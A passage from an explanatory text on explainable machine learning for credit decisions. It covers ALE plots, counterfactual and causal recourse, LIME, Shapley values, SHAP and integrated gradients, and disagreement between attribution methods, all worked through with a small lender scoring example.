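where f is the model, n is the number of people, and r₁ is everything else in the first person's file.

If all eight profiles of the scoring rule are equally common, the average score is 530 when everyone has a short account history and 585 when everyone has a long one. The curve shows an average gain of 55 points from a long history, although each applicant gains either 10 or 100. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends adding ICE plots, which show these differences by drawing a separate line for each person.

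The average can mislead more seriously when inputs are correlated. *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022) gives the example of a curve for height that sets everyone's height to 1.80 metres, including people who weigh 10 kilograms. The data contain nobody like that, so training did nothing to ensure a sensible output for such a person, yet that output counts towards the average. A lender's curve for income would likewise combine a surgeon's salary with the rest of a student's file.

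An analyst can avoid these impossible people by averaging only over those who really are about 1.80 metres tall. This produces a marginal plot, but because tall people also tend to be heavy, its curve for height picks up the effect of weight. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that a marginal plot can show an effect even for a feature with no predictive power.

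Accumulated local effects plots deal with both problems. To draw one for account age, an analyst takes the people whose accounts are between four and five years old. She runs the model on each person's file with the age set to four and then to five, and averages the differences between the two results. She repeats this for every other interval and adds up the averages to form a curve. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024), working with these small differences removes the unwanted effects of other features, and using only people in the interval avoids unrealistic cases.

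The curve still averages over many people, and it describes the model rather than the world. A supervisor could use it to check whether longer histories generally raise the score, but a refused applicant needs to know about her own file.

### Searching for the nearest approval

A counterfactual explanation states which different values in a person's data would have produced another result. Wachter and colleagues define it so that everything else in the file stays the same. The EU's Court of Justice suggested an explanation of this form, based on variations in a person's data.

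To find a counterfactual for a person with data x, they look for an altered file x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the output the person wants. The first term measures how far the model's output for the altered file is from that target, and d measures how far the altered file is from the real one. The number λ determines how much weight the target gets. The search has four steps:

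1. Hold the model's weights fixed, so that only the altered file can change.
2. Start from random values and adjust them little by little to reduce the total. The software that trains neural networks can do this.
3. Increase λ and search again, until the output is close enough to the target.
4. Repeat from other starting points, which may produce different answers. The organisation can offer several of them.

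The results depend heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues built a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their score on the law school admission test. They asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, the program returned values for race such as 0.3 and −0.4, although the data coded race only as 0 for white and 1 for black. When they restricted race to those two values, the program raised one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4 and lowered another's from 3.7 to −1.6. Grade averages vary much less than test scores, so even an absurd change in grades counted as a small distance.

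They therefore divided the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is the median of people's distances from the feature's median value. Adding up absolute changes instead of squares also tends to produce answers that alter only a few features. With this distance, none of the five students in the example needed a different grade average. One would have had an average prediction with a test score of 34.9 instead of 18.3.

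The counterfactuals for the two black students also changed their race to white, which proves that the network's output depended on race. The counterfactuals for the three white students left race unchanged, even though the same network was used. A counterfactual that doesn't mention race is therefore no evidence that race was irrelevant. Wachter and colleagues think statistical analysis of many decisions is a better way to find bias.

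A second network estimated women's risk of diabetes from eight measurements. According to one explanation, a woman's risk score would have been 0.51 if her plasma glucose concentration had been 158.3 and her insulin level 160.5. She cannot set those levels directly, and whatever she does to change them will probably affect other measurements, such as her body mass index.

Wachter and colleagues left such connections out on purpose, because they consider it extremely difficult to build an accurate causal model and explain it to lay people. They also want counterfactuals to help people check their records, and for that purpose it makes sense to treat features as independent. Correcting a mistyped card balance changes nothing else in the file, whereas actually paying off the card may change several other things at once.

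### The refused applicant's options

The scoring rule is small enough to search completely, so the table lists every combination of changes to the file of the applicant with 500 points.

| What is different | Points | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Long history | 510 | Refuse |
| Low balance | 510 | Refuse |
| No missed payment | 550 | Refuse |
| Long history, no missed payment | 560 | Refuse |
| Low balance, no missed payment | 560 | Refuse |
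| **Long history, low balance** | **610** | **Approve** |
| All three | 660 | Approve |

No single change reverses the refusal, and only one pair does.

A lender that used the method above would first have to replace the distance. If more than half of all applicants give the same answer to a yes/no question, the median absolute deviation is zero, and the formula divides by zero. The lender could count the changed entries instead. Suppose it does so, with a target of 600 points:

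| Altered file | Total when λ = 0.0003 | Total when λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| No change (500 points) | 3.00 | 10.0 |
| No missed payment (550) | **1.75** | 3.5 |
| Long history, low balance (610) | 2.03 | **2.1** |

At the lower λ, the program picks the clean payment record, which would leave her 50 points short. It finds the right answer only after λ has increased. A lender that stopped the search too early would give her false advice, but the lender could catch the mistake by running the altered file through the model.

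If the approved customer with 660 points lost either her long history or her low balance, her score would drop to 560 and the lender would refuse her. A missed payment would lower her score to 610, and she would still get the loan. A missed payment never changes the lender's decision about anyone, although removing it would raise the refused applicant's score more than any other single change.

All the statements in the next table are true, but most of them would mislead her.

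| What the lender writes | What she may conclude | Result if she acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| "You have a missed payment." | A clean record will get her the loan | 550, refused |
| "Your account history is too short." | She only has to wait | 510, refused |
| "Our customer with 660 points would be refused if her history were short." | A long history is what counts | 510, refused |
| "Your history, balance and payments all lowered your score." | She has to put all three right | 660, approved, after more effort than necessary |
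| "With a long history and a low balance, you would have scored 610 and been approved." | These two changes are enough | 610, approved |

Even with the last statement, she would not know that every route to approval requires both changes. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary from sufficient reasons and finds that nearly all existing tools produce one family of sufficient reasons. The lender could easily add a sentence saying that no other pair of changes would lead to approval, so that she doesn't try to make up for a short history with a clean payment record.

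American refusal notices can vary for a similar reason. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, describe two methods that the official interpretation of Regulation B suggests for choosing the principal reasons: a lender may compare the applicant with people who barely passed, or with all applicants. People who barely pass the scoring rule have 610 points, and she falls short of them on history and balance but not on payments. If nearly all applicants have a clean record, her missed payment might stand out most under the second method.

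### Changes a person can make

The search described so far could produce impossible advice, such as becoming ten years younger. It could also produce advice that is possible but unrealistic, such as the tenfold increase in income that Data Responsibly's *Principles for Making Transparent Algorithmic Systems* gives as an example.

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, restrict the search to changes a person can make. They look for the cheapest set of changes a for which

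f(x + a) = approve, with a in A(x)

The set A(x) contains the changes open to a person with features x. It excludes changes to features such as age and lets some others change in only one direction, since a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one. It also restricts features such as the number of credit cards to whole numbers.

The researchers write this as an integer program, a type of optimisation problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers. In their experiments, standard software took less than a tenth of a second per person to find the easiest change or prove that none existed. The proof is valuable because a less thorough search may miss a change that exists. To produce a list of options, which they call a flipset, the program rules out the combination of features it has just used and searches again. One refused credit card customer could reverse the decision with a latest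 payment of $790 instead of nothing, or with a payment of $515 and two months at a zero balance instead of one.

To compare models, they define the cost of a set of changes as the largest shift it requires in any one feature, measured in percentiles of the population. A cost of 0.25 means the person must move at least 25 percentiles on some feature, for example from the median income to the 75th percentile.

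The cost of recourse can vary a great deal between models that are almost equally accurate. In data on 30,000 credit card customers, Ustun and colleagues adjusted a setting that limits how many features a model uses. The error rate hardly changed, but the median cost of recourse rose from 0.20 to 0.39, and some people lost recourse. The cause was a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted, which someone who has defaulted cannot change. A lender could replace it with a feature that records recent defaults.

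Another experiment used data on 150,000 borrowers but trained a model without those under 35, because young adults are often missing from credit records. The median cost of recourse for young adults was 0.66 under this model, compared with 0.14 under a model trained on everyone. Both models approved the same share of people.

In the scoring example, suppose the lender deletes missed payments after a year and the applicant needs a loan within two years. She can lower her balance and clear her payment record, but she cannot build a long account history in time. Her score can reach only 560, so she has no recourse. Under the plain points table from the previous section, which awards 55 points each for a long history and a low balance, the same two changes would raise her score to 605 and get her the loan. A lender that compared the two rules only on accuracy would not notice this difference.

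The proof that no recourse exists works only for linear models, which add up weighted features. For other models, a lender can approximate the model near the applicant's data and may find useful changes, but it cannot prove that none exist.

Advice that is correct for the model can also be absurd. One of the published flipsets for a 28-year-old includes raising the number of payments made 60 to 89 days late from zero to one. Forbidding the program to suggest this would only hide the model's fault. Barocas and colleagues discuss the general problem. If a model favours people who have spent two to four years in a job over those who have spent five or more, someone who follows the advice to stay longer may overshoot the favoured range. A lender can prevent this by requiring the model to be monotonic, which means moving a feature in the recommended direction never makes the result worse.

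### Actions that change several entries at once

Barocas and colleagues imagine an applicant whose lender tells him to increase his income. He takes a better-paid job, which resets his length of employment, and the lender refuses him again. If he had waited for a raise, a smaller increase might have been enough, because his length of employment would have grown in the meantime.

The same thing can happen under the scoring rule. An applicant with a long account history, a high card balance and a missed payment has 510 points, and the lender truthfully tells her that a low balance would bring her to 610. She pays off the card and closes the account, which ends her long history and returns her to 510 points. Ustun and colleagues suggest that the lender also list the features she must leave unchanged, or give her advice with a safety margin.

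Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, include such side effects in the calculation. In their example, a bank grants a loan if the applicant's salary plus five times her bank balance reaches $225,000. She earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, which makes $200,000. An ordinary counterfactual would tell her to raise her salary to $100,000 or her balance to $30,000. But suppose people in her position save 30% of their salary:

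balance = 0.3 × salary + u

where u stands for everything else that affects her balance. The effect of a raise then takes three steps to calculate:

1. Work out u from her present data: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Set her salary to the new value, for example $85,000.
3. Recalculate what depends on it. Her balance becomes 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000.

Her total is now 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000. A raise of $10,000 is enough, whereas the ordinary counterfactual asked for $25,000.

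Good advice can also fail because of side effects. Karimi and colleagues describe farmers who move a rice paddy uphill because a model predicts a better yield there. The higher site is colder, so the yield may not improve.

They tested their method on German credit data. A 32-year-old man asked for $1,938 over 24 months, and the model classed him as a risky customer. The ordinary method's advice was to wait until he was 38. Their method's advice was to apply the following year for $800 less. For 50 refused people, advice that ignored causal links required on average 39% more effort with a logistic regression model and 65% more with a decision tree.

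These percentages depend on how the researchers measured effort and on whether their causal equations were right. They estimated the equations from the data by linear regression, which on its own finds only correlations. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) warns that learning a causal model from data requires assuming there is no hidden confounding, meaning that no unrecorded factor influences several features at once, and that this assumption can be unrealistic. For example, a person's health may affect both her salary and her savings without appearing in a bank's files.

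A simpler option for a lender without a reliable causal model is to list common actions, such as changing jobs or closing a card, and for each one rerun its model after changing all the entries that action usually alters. Wachter and colleagues similarly propose calculating a change in income together with a change of career.

### Choosing among true answers

When a model has many features, there are usually many ways to reverse a refusal. Designers can look for the one that changes the fewest features, makes the smallest changes, or produces a result that resembles real people's files. *RecourseBench* (2026), a framework for testing recourse methods, uses several measures because these aims conflict.

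Distance formulas compare features by how much they vary in the lender's data, not by how hard they are for an applicant to change. Barocas and colleagues point out that one lender's data might equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income and another's with $10,000, so the two could give the same applicant different advice. Lenders also know little about the rest of an applicant's life. Someone who plans to change jobs for better health insurance, for example, is unlikely to stay where he is to get a loan.

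The lender even chooses which outcome to explain. It might tell a woman how to qualify for a high-interest loan without mentioning that a cheaper one exists or explaining how to get it. The lender might earn more from the expensive loan.

The lender could offer the applicant several options, or let her try out changes herself. This would leave the choice to her, but each answer would reveal a little more of the model. The lender could instead collect more information about her to tailor its advice, but Barocas and colleagues think this would threaten her privacy, and therefore the autonomy the advice should support. They propose that lenders at least disclose how they generate explanations, and that legislators consider a duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. Lenders could disclose their method with little effort, but a duty of loyalty would be much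 harder to enforce because the lender is also selling her the loan.

A list of changes an applicant can make would leave out her age, even if the model lowered her score because of it. So when someone suspects discrimination, the lender needs to run a separate search that also varies age, sex and race.

### When the lender replaces the model

Most methods assume the model will stay the same, but lenders routinely retrain theirs. Suppose the lender raises its pass mark from 600 to 620 while the applicant is building up her account history and paying off her card. When she returns with 610 points, the lender refuses her again.

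The lender could have protected her by telling her to aim for 660 and also clear her missed payment. Researchers call such advice robust if it would probably still work after the model changes. *ElliCE* (2026) presents a method that searches for advice that works across an approximation of the Rashomon set, the almost equally accurate models described in the previous section.

Robust advice, which is meant to stay valid when the model is replaced, is harder to follow, and the added burden is greater for some people than for others. In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) ran 7,020 simulations on 39 data sets. In each, they trained a model, advised the people it refused, assumed that everyone followed the advice, and then trained replacement models on new data. Advice was more likely to remain valid when it moved people towards the kinds of files in which good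 outcomes clearly outnumber bad ones. These files tend to reflect how the majority behaves. In most settings, more durable advice came with larger differences in burden between demographic groups. Some methods kept making their advice more demanding after nearly all of it was already valid.

Ganesh and colleagues want lenders to share the burden. A lender that updates its model could train several equally good candidates and choose the one that honours the most advice. If a person's advice would hold under a randomly chosen candidate with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent candidates honours it is

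1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.5 and ten candidates, the formula gives 99.9%. But it covers one person at a time, while the lender has to use a single model for everyone, and a model that keeps one applicant's advice valid may not do so for another. In the simulations, choosing among 10 or 100 candidates increased the share of advice that remained valid, mainly where that share had been moderate, but the share did not always reach 100%.

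The simulations also assume that people follow the advice exactly. Barocas and colleagues call for research on what people do after they receive an explanation, including long-term records of how earlier applicants eventually succeeded. Lenders could also use these records to learn which changes are realistic.

According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues have argued for a stronger protection, in which the law would treat a counterfactual as a promise. An applicant who made the recommended changes would get the loan even if the lender had changed its model since. This would give lenders a reason to check their advice before sending it. Lenders would probably insist on a time limit, because they cannot foresee a recession or a rise in defaults. But a promise that expired after two years would not help the applicant with 500 points, who needs more time than that to build a long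 account history.

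## Dividing a decision among its inputs

An American lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons, and to choose them it has to rank the features in the applicant's file. Feature attribution methods produce such a ranking by assigning each feature a share of the model's output for a single case. Many of these methods only require running the model, so a lender can use them on a model that nobody can interpret.

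### Fitting a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It relies on the fact that a curve often looks almost straight from close up. The software works in five steps:

1. Describe the case as a list of yes/no items that a person can understand, such as which words a text contains.
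2. Create variations of the case by switching off random items.
3. Run the model on each variation.
4. Give each variation z a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original case and σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. Find the simple model g that minimises Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where f is the original model. Usually g is a weighted sum of a few items, and the weights in that sum are the explanation.

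The results can be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a program that classified newsgroup posts as being about Christianity or atheism. The program was 94% accurate on test posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The program would probably have failed on text from other sources.

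LIME's result depends on σ, as the scoring rule shows. Suppose the lender uses all eight profiles as variations and D² is the number of entries in which a profile differs from the file of the applicant with 500 points. Each changed entry then multiplies the profile's weight by the same factor r, which depends on σ. The fitted sum gives a clean payment record 50 points, and a long history and a low balance 10 + 90r/(1 + r) points each.

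| Factor r for each changed entry | Long history | Low balance | No missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 55 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 28 | 28 | 50 |

The lender's model is the same in every row, but the main reason for the refusal changes from history and balance to the missed payment. The fitted sum can also predict the wrong decision. With r = 0.5, an applicant with a long history, a low balance and a missed payment gets 570 points from the fitted sum, which would mean a refusal. The lender's rule gives her 610 and approves her.

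Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is strongly nonlinear even near the case, there may be no faithful explanation of this kind. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the variations and telling the user the result. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that LIME's fitting procedure involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Random sampling is presumably one of them, since a second run uses different variations and may produce different weights.

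### Sharing out the gap between two cases

Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in a 1953 paper on cooperative games, divide a joint cost among the people who caused it. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) explains how researchers apply the same idea to models, dividing a model's output among its features.

In the version called Baseline Shapley, an analyst starts from a reference profile and switches its features one by one to the applicant's values. She records how much the output changes at each step, repeats this for every possible order, and averages the changes for each feature. In the example, the reference profile is the approved customer with 660 points, and the applicant has 500. The table lists the points lost when each feature switches.

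| Order of switching | History | Balance | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| History, balance, payments | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| History, payments, balance | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Payments, history, balance | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Balance, history, payments | 10 | 100 | 50 |
| Balance, payments, history | 10 | 100 | 50 |
| Payments, balance, history | 10 | 100 | 50 |
| **Average** | **55** | **55** | **50** |

Whichever of history and balance switches first costs 100 points, because it also removes the 90-point bonus for having both. The general formula for the share of feature i is

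φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S is a set of features that have already switched, |S| is the size of that set, and v(S) is the output after they have switched. The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For account history, the formula gives 100/3 + 100/6 + 10/6 + 10/3 = 55 points lost. The number of sets doubles with each additional feature, so software usually estimates the shares for models with many features.

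Shapley values are popular because no other way of dividing up the output satisfies all four of these axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole gap, as 55 + 55 + 50 = 160 does.
- Dummy: a feature that the model never uses gets nothing.
- Symmetry: two features get equal shares if the model treats them alike and their values match in both cases. History and balance meet this condition.
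- Linearity: if a score is the sum of two parts, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in the parts. The term 10h gives history 10 points, and the term 90hc gives it another 45.

Each axiom sounds reasonable, and together they allow only one division. Without symmetry, for instance, an analyst could always switch history first and balance second. The resulting shares of 100, 10 and 50 would satisfy the other three axioms but treat two interchangeable features very differently.

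### What a share of 55 points means

The Shapley values rank history and balance slightly above the missed payment. Changing one feature at a time in the applicant's file gives a different ranking.

| Calculation | History | Balance | Payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, from the approved customer to the applicant | 55 | 55 | 50 | 160 |
| Points the applicant gains if only this feature improves | 10 | 10 | 50 | 70 |
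| Points the approved customer loses if only this feature worsens | 100 | 100 | 50 | 250 |

All three rows are correct. The Shapley values divide the difference between two people. The second row shows what each improvement alone would do for the applicant, which makes the missed payment look like the main reason. The third shows what each setback would do to the approved customer. The Shapley value of 55 for history is the average of the 10 and 100 points in the rows below it.

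None of the rows shows that the applicant needs both a long history and a low balance to be approved, or that her missed payment made no difference to the decision. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of features sufficient for the prediction. Her short history alone guarantees a refusal, and so does her high balance, so the missed payment is irrelevant in this sense, even though it receives 50 of the 160 points.

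The Shapley ranking puts history and balance first only because of the numbers in the rule. If a clean payment record were worth 60 points instead of 50, a missed payment would have the largest Shapley share, even though it still couldn't change anyone's decision.

Sundararajan and Najmi describe attributions as "a kind of forced linearization" of a model. This is literally true in the example, because the shares of 55, 55 and 50 are also the weights in the plain points table from an earlier section, 500 + 55h + 55c + 50p. That table and the original rule have the same Shapley values for this applicant, but they give different decisions for two of the eight profiles. Someone who sees only the shares cannot tell which one the lender uses.

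### SHAP and its claim to be unique

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP, the most widely known software for estimating Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee observed that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain a prediction as a sum of one number per feature. They argued that only Shapley values give such a sum three desirable properties. First, the sum matches the model's output for the case. Second, missing features get a share of zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much to every combination of features as it did before, that feature's share does not fall.

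LIME's usual weights do not guarantee these properties. With r = 0.5, for example, LIME's fitted sum gives the refused applicant 490 points instead of 500. Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if it weights each variation by

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where M is the number of features, s is the number still switched on, and C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of M. The weight is infinite when all features are on or all are off, which forces the sum to be exact in those two cases. They call this method Kernel SHAP, and it needs fewer runs of the model than earlier sampling methods for similar accuracy.

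Sundararajan and Najmi found a mistake in the argument for uniqueness. Lundberg and Lee had claimed that symmetry follows from their other properties, but shares based on a single fixed order of switching have those properties without being symmetric. Adding symmetry back as an axiom fixes this. A more serious difficulty is that the axioms apply only after someone has decided what the output is when a feature is "absent". As with the Bayreuth court's order to leave out items of data, an analyst has to replace the missing feature with some value, and different choices produce different Shapley values.

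### Integrated gradients for neural networks

Switching features on and off suits yes/no data, but the inputs of a neural network usually vary continuously. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan presented in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), moves all the features together along a straight line from the reference x′ to the case x. At every point on the line, the method records how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each feature:

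IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The number α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the case. For image networks, the reference is often a black image. As with Shapley values, the shares add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the case and the reference. The method works only on models whose output changes smoothly enough to have slopes, which rules out collections of decision trees.

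If the scoring rule accepted values between 0 and 1, the slope for history would be 10 + 90c. As c falls from 1 to 0 along the line, the average slope is 55, the same as the Shapley value. But the two methods often differ. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the function (x₁ + x₂)³, which rises from 0 to 216 as the inputs go from (0, 0) to (5, 1). Integrated gradients assigns 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂, in proportion to their sizes, while Baseline Shapley assigns them 170 and 46.

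Integrated gradients was also presented as the only method of its kind with certain properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to this claim, then gives four sets of axioms that, within a class of methods, only integrated gradients satisfies. Shapley values satisfy a different set, so a lender can use the axioms to choose between the methods only if it has a reason to prefer one set to another.

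### Choosing the comparison

An attribution explains why one output differs from another, so its numbers depend on the reference. The table shows four ways to divide the same refusal among its inputs. For the third row, the applicant's shares are calculated against each of the eight profiles and then averaged, with all eight treated as equally common.

| Reference and output | Gap | History | Balance | Payments |
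|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved customer with all three features, points | 160 | 55 | 55 | 50 |
| Barely approved customer with a missed payment, points | 110 | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| All eight profiles, points | 57.5 | 16.25 | 16.25 | 25 |
| Approved customer with all three features, decision (1 = approve, 0 = refuse) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The missed payment is the main reason for the refusal if the lender compares the applicant with everyone who applied, but contributes nothing to it if the comparison is with someone who barely passed. The official interpretation of Regulation B suggests both comparisons to American lenders.

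*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) favours the average output as a baseline because a single reference case can be arbitrary. Sundararajan and Najmi see an advantage in being able to choose the reference case. A lender could pick a reference customer of the same age as the applicant, so that age gets no share of the decision and the explanation covers only things she can change. Such an explanation, like a list of changes she can make, does not help someone who suspects age discrimination.

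The last row shows that the choice of output also matters. In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) compared the Shapley values for a model's probabilities, the logarithm of the odds and its yes/no decisions. They found that switching between these outputs could change which feature was most important and even whether a feature counted for or against a person. They conclude that a model has no unique Shapley explanation.

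Grouping or splitting related features in the database also changes their shares of the points, so it can change how they rank. If the lender combines history and balance into one feature called "established credit", that feature's share of the 160 points is 110. If the lender instead records missed card payments and missed loan payments separately, the 50 points for payments might split into two shares of 25.

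Grouping features can also change their combined share. Suppose a lender awards a bonus of 90 points only to people who have all three features. Each feature's share is 30 points, so history and balance together get 60. If the analyst first combines history and balance into one feature, that group gets 45 points and payments get the other 45. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a similar problem with Deep SHAP, a fast version of SHAP that works through a neural network layer by layer. Two networks that compute the same function can receive different attributions because their internal steps differ.

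### Credit for an input the model never reads

When an analyst compares an applicant with a whole population, she has to decide how to fill in the features she leaves out. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common ways. She can draw the missing values at random, regardless of the features she keeps, draw them from people who resemble the applicant on those features, or use a causal model of how the features influence one another.

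Filling in features with values from similar people can give credit to an input that the model does not use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show this with two features that always have the same value. Their example fits the lender from the first section, whose model uses only postcodes. Suppose half of the lender's applicants live in accepted districts and have high incomes, and the other half live in refused districts and have low incomes. One applicant is a woman from a refused district, so her income is low. The table lists the model's average output, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, when the analyst fixes different sets of her features and fills in the rest.

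| Features fixed at her values | Others drawn from similar people | Others drawn regardless |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Postcode | 0 | 0 |
| Income | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

If the analyst draws the absent values from similar people, fixing the woman's low income implies that she lives in a refused district, so the output falls by 0.5. Fixing income after postcode changes nothing. Income's share is the average of these two changes, ½ × (0.5 + 0) = 0.25, and postcode gets the other 0.25. Half of the refusal is therefore attributed to her low income, although income is not an input to the model. If the analyst instead draws the absent values independently of the fixed ones, income gets 0 and postcode gets the full 0.5.

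The problem also occurs with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients, and the trained model did not use seven of the ten features. Shapley values based on similar patients still gave those seven features a share. When the researchers added a tiny amount of noise, no two patients had the same value for any feature, so fixing any one feature was enough to identify the patient, and all ten features received identical shares.

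Janzing and colleagues conclude that analysts should draw values for absent features independently of the features that are present. Their reasoning is causal. Software computes its output from the values it receives, and changing one input leaves the others as they are, however closely the features are linked in the outside world. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with values drawn conditional on the present features, but used independent draws as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was the right method and warn against "improving" it.

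However, independent draws produce the same unrealistic combinations of feature values as partial dependence plots. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) cites an argument that shares based on independent draws can be incorrect when features are highly correlated. It proposes using causal knowledge instead, and splitting each feature's share into a direct effect on the prediction and an indirect effect through other features. As with causal recourse, the accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the causal assumptions.

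Independent draws seem safer for a refusal notice, because Regulation B does not allow this lender to give income as a reason. A regulator who wants to know whether postcodes stand in for income could find out more directly by measuring the correlation between the two.

### What attributions cannot reveal

People often use attributions to predict what a model would do if an input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, give the example of a study of clinical trials, which took Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the results. They prove that such inferences can be no better than guessing, under three conditions:

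- The method is complete, meaning that its shares add up to the difference between the case and the reference, and linear, meaning that when a model simply adds up separate terms for its features, each share depends only on that feature's own term. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.
- The feature can take many values, and the reference data include some that lie outside the range of changes the user cares about.
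- The model could be any member of a class that includes functions made of a few straight pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size form such a class.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a small raise would increase or decrease an applicant's score, and sees only the attributions. Let a be the lowest probability, over all models in the class for which a raise helps, that she correctly says it helps. Let b be the corresponding probability for models where it hurts. Whatever rule she uses to interpret the attributions, the theorem states that

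a + b ≤ 1

She could achieve a + b = 1 by tossing a coin.

The proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways near the applicant but have the same attribution. This is easy with one feature. Suppose the applicant earns £30,000, the reference customer earns £50,000, and both models give the applicant 500 points and the reference customer 600. In the first model, the score rises steadily by 5 points per £1,000. In the second, it falls to 475 at £35,000 and then climbs to 600 at £50,000. Income accounts for the whole 100-point gap in both models, because it is the only feature. But a £1,000 raise would increase the applicant's score under the first model and reduce it under the second. She cannot tell which from the attribution, because it depends on the model's behaviour all the way to £50,000, not just near £30,000.

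The theorem covers the worst case, so it does not prove that attributions fail on the models lenders train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets, including one on credit approvals, and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions revealed the direction of a feature's effect and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and plain gradients, which focus on inputs similar to the case being explained, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

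The result leaves several options open. If a model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour exactly. The slope at the applicant's own data is reliable for a sufficiently small change. Anyone who can run the model can also test a change directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if the output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which changing ten features by 5% moves the output by more than 1%, without false alarms. A lender could easily run the model that many times, unlike an applicant with a limited number of queries.

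The theorem does not apply to the scoring rule because the rule's features have only two values, but comparing the rule with the plain points table illustrates the same problem.

### How often methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One recalled a refused loan for which one method showed a bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it counting in favour of approval.

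The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients. On a neural network trained to reproduce COMPAS risk ratings from seven features, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data with 20 features, and stronger still on news articles, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top words. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered (rank correlation 0.90), but integrated gradients and another gradient method showed almost no agreement about individual pixels (0.001).

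The methods probably disagree partly because they measure different things. On the COMPAS data, two methods that use slopes at the case agreed strongly with each other, as did two that also take the size of the inputs into account, but the two pairs disagreed. The scoring rule similarly gives 10, 10 and 50 for single changes to the applicant's file and 55, 55 and 50 for the comparison with the approved customer, and both sets of numbers are correct.

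Data scientists rarely resolve disagreements that way, however. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses about how they handled such conflicts, participants described an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or did not know what to do. They chose Kernel SHAP in about two thirds of the disagreements that involved it. Someone can also deliberately make such methods give misleading explanations.

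*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, with a setting that controls how much. A lender would then not have to choose between conflicting lists, but agreement does not make a list correct. SHAP and integrated gradients could assign the same importance to an applicant's income and still not show whether a raise would help her.

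### From shares to the reasons in a notice

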